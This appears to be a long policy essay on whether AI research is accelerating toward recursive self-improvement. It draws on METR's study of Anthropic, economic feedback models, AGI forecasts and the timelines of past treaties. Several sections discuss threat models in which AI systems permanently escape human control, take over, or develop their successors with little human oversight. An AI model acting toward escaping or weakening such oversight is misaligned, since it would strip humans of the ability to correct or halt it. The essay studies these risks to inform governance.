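METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and published their findings on 5 November. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the public version in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. The Indian Express reports that three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, so the study covers progress the public had not yet seen.

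METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is a judgement, and METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main published support is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

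METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from the use of AI, but it calls that number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

If Anthropic's pace of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, rather than doubling it. The difference could matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for which safeguards it needs as its models improve. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Naam describes that threshold as requiring AI alone to double the pace. If he is right, 1.7 falls slightly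 short, though METR's uncertainty is much larger than the gap.

Most of the help comes from AI working as an assistant, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, although METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

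METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that a lack of new algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. The 12 months also cover only half of the time left before Glenn's deadline of November 2028.

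### How far to trust the doubling

Hardly anyone outside METR and Anthropic can check these conclusions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

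Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and they have some reason to. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. That makes the finding more believable than if it had confirmed what they already thought.

Later studies may be easier to check. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. This arrangement is separate from the November study. Under it, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public, but Anthropic still chooses who evaluates it.

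The index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, partway through METR's baseline. If the new method doubled Anthropic's pace for the last 8 of the baseline's 19 months, the average pace over the baseline would be about 1.4 times the original. Anthropic would then seem to speed up by another 1.4 times just by continuing at the doubled pace, even if AI did none of the research.

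Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. If the whole frontier had sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025, Epoch AI's index should since have risen by about 27 points a year, well above the rates that Epoch AI and OpenAI have measured. The unreleased models are the best evidence against Naam's argument. thezvi points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, but that a single jump no longer explains the results once the newer internal models are included.

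METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further and scores on the index have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. These reasons appear in the opening of METR's report, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

Anthropic has very likely sped up, and AI is fairly likely to be the main reason. There is much less evidence that the whole industry is moving twice as fast as before.

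### What researchers say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because individual gains don't raise the whole company's productivity by the same amount. For example, a researcher who can write an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for the chips to run it.

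People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19% longer. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helps these developers most, so their absence makes the gain look smaller. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. It thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than in early 2025, but couldn't say how much.

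Anthropic has relied on opinions of this kind in its official assessments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report based its case about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that AI could speed up research a great deal before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found that roughly this had happened at Anthropic.

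The amount of code engineers produce can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled how much an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree.

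In a simple model of this kind, research output is *C*^*a* × *R*^(1 − *a*), where *C* is code, *R* is everything else and *a* is the importance of code. If *R* stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^*a*, which is 2.8 if *a* is one half, 2 if it is one third and 1.5 if it is one fifth. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the multiplier when *a* is one third falls from 2 to 1.6. These numbers are similar to METR's, but a more productive researcher doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same factor if computing power limits that progress.

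### What AI does by itself

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic based the figures on ratings by its own models.

The rise is striking, but Claude's 26% of the work doesn't account for 26% of the difficulty. Even if Claude did its share instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast if the steps had to be done in sequence and the other 74% took as long as before. A doubling would have to come largely from people using AI to work faster on the rest, which fits what staff told METR.

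OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The label seems generous, given that in October OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks lasting four to eight hours. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months before Glenn's deadline.

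Being good at engineering also doesn't make an agent good at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and Anthropic has trained stronger models since. Still, the result is consistent with METR's earlier finding that agents' code showed weakness under human review.

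This weakness in judgement matters more to the length of the window than the share of code that AI writes. As long as people have to choose the questions and recognise bad answers, they limit the speed of research and can also notice if something is going wrong. If AI learns to make these judgements, the limit and the oversight could disappear at about the same time.

### Which doubts are out of date

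Some well-known doubts about an acceleration are older than METR's study. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* answered that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute. METR has since seen several newer models and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. Todd now extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

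The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. METR's range now starts at 1.3. Anthropic's estimates were also lower until recently. Its September system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer unreleased models, so these three numbers don't show that the pace kept rising that quickly.

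Naam's critique, published in late November, takes METR's report into account. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very fast progress, overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do today by more than a hundredfold. His calculation uses a rather favourable figure for OpenAI, which he raised to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. He used little data from Anthropic because it had published much less detail than OpenAI, and he called Anthropic's redactions irresponsible.

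Naam and METR could both be right, since they measure different things. Agents that often fail at messy half-hour tasks could still double the pace of research if people give them thousands of clean ones. The conflict is over what caused the speed-up. Imas and Garicano, the economists Naam cites, point to spending and other inputs, whereas METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. These explanations may overlap, because some of the spending pays for AI agents. But if progress depends on buying ever more of the agents' work, it will slow when spending slows.

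McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its Responsible Scaling Policy. To settle the disagreement, the analysis would need to show how much progress Anthropic would have made with the same chips and staff but much less help from AI.

### From three years to one

This evidence can change a three-year estimate, as one forecaster's record shows. In December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic wrote in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* that his median forecast was for AGI to arrive in three years, at the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He advised readers to concentrate on what had to happen before AGI, so he treated its arrival as roughly the end of the window, though he allowed that people might still contribute for about a year afterwards.

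In February 2026 he moved his median to the end of 2029. An edited copy of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* explains that his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too optimistic about AI, and that AI progress had affected the world less than he expected. On 17 November he returned his median to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report as his main reason. This was his original date, now about one year away instead of three.

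Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer as his two-year change, though that seems like a lot to change because of one report. In February he thought AGI was 3.9 years away. If AI had then progressed at twice the pace he had assumed, the nine months to November would have used up about 1.5 of those years. The remaining 2.4 would take 1.2 years at the doubled pace, so AGI would arrive in January 2028. Using METR's low figure of 1.3 instead of 2 moves the date to February 2029, and using its high figure of 3 moves it to around the end of May 2027. Glenn's deadline falls within that range.

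The calculation assumes that his February forecast didn't already include some acceleration. If it did, he has counted part of the speed-up twice. It also assumes that progress on well-specified tasks carries over to 95% of remote work, which METR didn't measure.

Jurkovic predicted politics less well. In his 2024 scenario, the US government took close control of the AGI companies in late 2026. ETV Bharat reported that in November the Trump administration was still encouraging the companies to police themselves. Elsewhere, Jurkovic gives perhaps early 2028 as his median date for superintelligence if there is no slowdown. He adds that in many scenarios, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. In those scenarios, the window closes before AGI arrives.

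Others reacted similarly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes how the alignment researcher Paul Christiano came to expect very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. thezvi also shortened his own forecasts, but warns that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the most likely outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He thinks a plan that fails if progress takes longer is as bad as one that assumes more time. These forecasters were partly responding to the same study of one company, so their agreement adds little to what METR found.

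### What twice the pace means for three years

Doubling the pace of progress halves the time to AGI, but calculating a date also requires knowing how far away AGI was at the old pace. The table shows the time left from December 2026 for several distances, measured in years of progress at the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. It covers METR's range and assumes that the new pace stays constant.

| Distance to AGI at the old pace | 1.3 times as fast | Twice as fast | 3 times as fast |
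|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 12 years | 9.2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 24 years | 18.5 years | 12 years | 8 years |

At twice the old pace, AGI would arrive before Glenn's deadline only if it was less than four years away at the old pace. Someone who thought it was 24 years away, like the median member of the expert panel, should now expect it in about 12 years if the whole field has sped up as much as Anthropic. The doubling makes a three-year window more likely, but it isn't enough by itself to convince anyone who thinks AGI is a long way off.

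Simply halving the wait in the earlier extrapolations would count some of the progress twice. The estimate that AI could do a working year's software task by July 2028 assumed a doubling every four months. That rate was based partly on Anthropic's models up to March 2026, so it already includes some of the speed-up that halving the 28-month wait, to May 2027, would add again.

The pace could keep rising if faster research produces AI that speeds up research further, or fall if money runs short or companies slow down as Amodei has asked. METR's 12-month outlook is some evidence against an early stall at Anthropic, but it doesn't cover the second half of the time before the deadline.

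The doubling affects governments more directly, because laws and treaties still take as long to write. If the whole frontier now moves at twice the old pace, a three-year programme of legislation has to keep up with what would once have been six years of AI progress.

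## Models of when decisions stop making a difference

The evidence so far is mostly about when AI will reach some level of ability, but how long people can still change the outcome depends on what would stop them.

### What could close the window

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) described how AI might automate its own development. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio. Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, both in a personal capacity. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, explains in a summary that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Since companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers and squeeze years of progress into months. The paper calls the evidence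 for this preliminary. Axios reported on it under the headline *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026).

Research that becomes too fast to supervise could help close the window. Suppose a regulator takes three months to examine a new model. At the old pace, the findings are three months out of date when they appear. If research runs ten times as fast, the field makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in two and a half years. People could still halt the research at this stage, so its speed doesn't close the window by itself, but they would be relying on badly outdated information.

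The window would close completely if humans lost control of AI. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, lists the risk that very capable systems permanently escape human control once people stop overseeing automated research. The window would then have a real closing date, though people might not notice it at the time.

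Decisions could also stop making a difference if one group gained so much power that nobody else's choices mattered. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its research speeds up tenfold. Before the rival reaches the same point, the company makes two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. Theft could narrow such a lead. InfoCom reports a concern that even the prospect of a decisive advantage might start an international conflict.

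Early rules can also become hard to change. If the first states to reach valuable resources in space keep them, later governments will find it difficult to take them back. The window would close gradually, one issue at a time.

The first three of these don't require AGI as most surveys define it, because an AI that is superb at AI research but poor at running a hospital could cause them.

### Which problems can wait for AI help

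If advanced AI could solve the problems it creates, governments would have less to do in advance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems. But they argue that others will arise before it exists, and that some solutions work only if people start on them earlier.

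In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into a decade, while people think and hold meetings at the same speed as before. They imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have taken a much riskier course. The same acceleration is like technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

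MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why a task might not wait:

- The solution takes a long time. Reforming a slow institution is an example, because AI advice doesn't remove notice periods, elections or ratification votes.
- An early precedent will be hard to reverse. This applies to property claims in space and to the first laws on the rights of digital beings.
- People don't yet know who will win. States may agree to share power while each of them could still turn out to be the weaker party, but the eventual winner will have little reason to sign.
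- The task determines who gets help from superintelligence, or how good the help is. AI can't do this work for people who don't have access to it.

By these standards, detailed rules for distributing AGI's wealth could probably wait, provided governments keep the power to tax it, but agreements to share power probably couldn't. Glenn's UN agency would also have to start early, because it would take a long time to build and needs the consent of states that might later be strong enough to refuse. Preventing AI takeover can't wait for superintelligent help, because people would have to trust the systems they were worried about. Weaker AI could help somewhat, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building tools for forecasting and negotiation now.

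This makes Glenn's deadline look more sensible for some items than for others. It doesn't show how long governments have, which depends mostly on how strongly AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

### How the feedback works

In the models economists usually use for research, more researchers make more discoveries, but each discovery makes the next one harder. The key number for AI is *r*, the number of times software capability doubles when research input doubles once.

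Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the research effort. A standard model says that

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *λ* is how much extra effort speeds up discovery and *β* is how quickly ideas become harder to find. In this model *r* = *λ*/*β*. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). It rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

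Suppose *λ* = 1 and the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 2, the next doublings take 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months, and the model predicts infinitely many doublings in under 14 months, though something would obviously stop this in reality. If *r* is one half, the doublings take 4, 8, 16 and 32 months, and the explosion fizzles out.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that *r* is about 1, because each year developers have needed about a third as much computing power as the year before to train a model of given ability, while research effort has roughly tripled. This is right on the boundary, and the inputs are uncertain. Other estimates they collect put the annual gain in efficiency between 1.5-fold and tenfold. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply an *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. They measure somewhat different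 things, since the lowest covers only pretraining at small scale and the highest covers the whole process of making a model. But the range is too wide to tell from history whether full automation would lead to an explosion.

### Chips, experiments and training runs

The model's most doubtful assumption is that AI researchers can replace every other input to research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, mostly experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips could each run very few experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments better, but nobody knows how much that would help. One attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

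Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Past algorithmic gains were larger at large scale, so if the stock of chips stopped growing, AI might invent methods that nobody had enough chips to use.

Automation will also be uneven. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that step to zero, training would still need half as much as before, so its efficiency would double only once. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, especially in work where computers can easily check the result.

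Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that runaway growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, there could be at most four generations a year, however capable each one was. Progress could still be faster than exponential, which might be fast enough to overwhelm a government.

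However, the stock of chips isn't fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This second feedback loop is slower, but it could keep progress accelerating even if *r* were somewhat below 1.

### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI progress probably wasn't self-sustaining. Self-sustaining progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips, so Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before without meeting this condition.

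They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and roughly between the two models' releases, Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably further below the threshold.

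This finding is fragile in two ways. First, the threshold depends on *r*. If *r* were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% gain per point. Second, the 9% is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the gain from the latest point. In Anthropic's staff polls, the reported benefit doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If the newer model is five points better (a guess), the gain is about 14% per point, almost at the original threshold. The polls are weak evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

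Such an acceleration might be narrow. AI could improve quickly at mathematics, coding and optimising algorithms, but slowly at work whose results are hard to check. Slow progress there would protect many jobs and keep the economy looking fairly normal for a while, but an AI that excelled only at research and hacking could still help one company or state gain decisive power.

### What feedback does to three years

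Three years of progress at the old pace takes 18 months if the pace doubles and stays there, but only about 12 months if it then keeps doubling every year. The difference is much greater for larger amounts of progress, as the table shows. In the fading case, the pace starts at double the old one, but half of the extra speed disappears each year.

| Distance to AGI at the old pace | Speed-up fades | Pace stays at double | Pace doubles every year |
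|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 6 years | 4.6 years | 3 years | 1.6 years |
| 12 years | 10.6 years | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| 24 years | 22.6 years | 12 years | 3.2 years |

Someone who thinks AGI is 24 years away at the old pace and someone who thinks it is three years away disagree by only about two years on the calendar in the right-hand column, but by more than twenty in the fading column. So for anyone whose forecast isn't already very short, whether the feedback grows or fades matters more than how far away AGI seemed before. The right-hand column requires the pace to reach about 19 times the old rate after 3.2 years, which limits on chips and experiments may well prevent.

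### Forecasts from these models

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they knew so much detail made the whole scenario less likely. Lifland expected superhuman coding later, in 2030.

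*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, which would put the rise to superintelligence somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Their political prediction that China would merge its AI projects had apparently not come true. This is a good record for such a specific forecast, although they graded their own forecast and the predicted intelligence explosion cannot yet be checked.

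Their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), includes a simple forecasting method. It takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding at the leading companies, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled coding speed, that the remainder doubled every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts that point in May 2028. But he treated a current speed-up of 1.04 as roughly the lower bound, which would move the date to spring 2030.

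The table uses three of the group's milestones. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that the company would rather keep than its whole human research staff. The highest milestone is AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
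|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, according to every author | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Lifland, Halstead and colleagues |

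Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives METR's study of Anthropic as the biggest single reason for the November change and puts AI's own contribution to the speed-up at 1.7-fold. Under three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched that figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

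A model that gave a 4% probability to what happened next is probably wrong somewhere, and the authors say they couldn't establish where. That makes the February 2027 date hard to take seriously. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2-fold, which would not have been very surprising. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the model, but several of them use Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Naam's figures for real research tasks are another reason to doubt the earliest dates.

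thezvi, who was also alarmed by the report, puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is one of the few to comment on the closing date itself, and calls it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027. Christiano's fear of a catastrophe within months is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Most of them think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

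Since August, the AI Futures forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they estimate the earliest plausible dates and don't account for companies or governments slowing down.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a countdown. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, and that people and organisations will stay in control of it.

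Their case depends on the difference between what AI can do and what people do with it. A new model can be released overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, change procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. AI adoption so far fits this pattern. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

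Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes. If an AI system makes bad loans, customers complain, courts hear cases and regulators change the rules before every bank has installed it. An intelligent system also doesn't become powerful unless people give it power, and they can limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to switch it off. There would then be many small windows, most of which reopen, and no deadline for creating a UN agency. Rushing could do harm, because licensing rules that only a few companies could meet would concentrate power in those companies.

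Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't refute the view that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns readers who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might not understand it, since it is about more than the latest model.

When Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research, Narayanan also objected that automating tasks is several steps away from faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many companies already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and users have seen no clear improvement in their software. He expects the same in research, with AI doing any task that someone can specify and people doing the essential work between those tasks. He says that scientific progress as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists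 became more productive, and that AI could worsen the slowdown by giving everyone similar ideas.

This argument is good when applied to the economy but less convincing for AI laboratories. An AI company can use its model for research before hospitals or banks adopt it, and its staff adopt new models within days. Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to prevent a loss of control that began inside the company. METR's finding is also evidence against the claim that automation hasn't sped up progress, at least on tasks that are easy to score. But the claim that people will remain a bottleneck has held up so far, and METR's interviews at Anthropic support it.

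Narayanan does accept that control could break at the point he calls "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people. He thinks this would be a better target for regulation than computing power. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but wrote *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) in a personal capacity, makes a similar distinction. He is not alarmed by weak recursion, his term for a technology helping to produce more of itself, but he wants laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight.

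### What would tell the two models apart

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two views imply different things about the next year or two.

| What to watch | If feedback dominates | If AI is normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress as AI leads nearly all research tasks | Climbs well above double and keeps rising | Rises moderately, then levels off |
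| Research gain per point on the Epoch index | Passes about 15% | Stays below it |
| Progress if companies buy fewer new chips | Continues | Slows soon afterwards |
| Time between generations of models | Keeps shrinking | Stays at several months |
| Messy work outside code and mathematics | Follows within a year or so | Lags by many years |
| Serious accidents | Happen faster than companies can fix the causes | Lead to repairs that hold |

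The top row is the most useful because both sides have made predictions about it. Narayanan predicts no sudden change as Claude's share of research tasks approaches 100%. Todd's extrapolation puts that around the end of 2027, and AI Futures expects a superhuman AI researcher by then. Suppose Claude leads 90% of Anthropic's research by early 2028. If the company is still improving its models at about twice the old pace, that would be strong evidence against the feedback models. A pace five times the old one would be strong evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology.

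Outsiders can't make most of these observations without the companies' help. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. According to InfoCom, Chan and colleagues want governments to require similar disclosures. Publishing most of these numbers wouldn't reveal how any particular model works, so commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse here than it was for the material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

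The test may also come too late to be much use. If the feedback models are right, the clearest evidence for them is a rapid rise in the pace of research, and governments might then have only months to act on it. Waiting until 2028 to find out would do fairly little harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

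## How long treaties, agencies and laws have taken

The UN's scientific panel on AI thinks the window for effective global governance is still open but may not stay open for long, according to UN News' *AI explained*. Whether or not AI speeds itself up, what governments can finish before it closes depends on how long treaties, agencies and laws take to put in place. The best guide to that is how long earlier ones took.

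### From proposal to force

The table times eight international agreements and three AI laws, from an early formal step to the day they took legal effect.

| Case | Starting point | Adopted or signed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Eisenhower's UN speech, December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Geneva talks open, October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 11 months |
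| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | UN resolution, December 1961 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Geneva working group, March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | UN negotiating group meets, January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
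| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| UN climate convention | UN resolution, December 1990 | May 1992 | March 1994 | 3 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Illinois law on AI in employment | Bill, February 2023 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 2 years 10 months |
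| New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI | Bill, March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

Only one of the eight international agreements took effect within three years. Three more took less than four years, and the other four nearly five or longer. The state laws were quicker because a single legislature can act without anyone else's consent. They also require less than Glenn calls for. New York will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to get a licence.

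A law or agency can also exist for years before it does its main job. The IAEA opened in 1957 but didn't adopt its first rules for inspecting reactors until 1961, seven years after Eisenhower's speech. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply only from December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery from August 2028, about seven years after the Commission proposed the law. The EU postponed both dates this year, largely because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. The Commission also wrote its proposal before ChatGPT came out, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the law.

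### What made the fast cases fast

After years of talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and agreed on the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty by 25 July. Only three governments had to agree, the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened all of them, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft the year before. The negotiators also dropped the hardest part, a ban on underground tests, because they couldn't agree on inspections. The treaty banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

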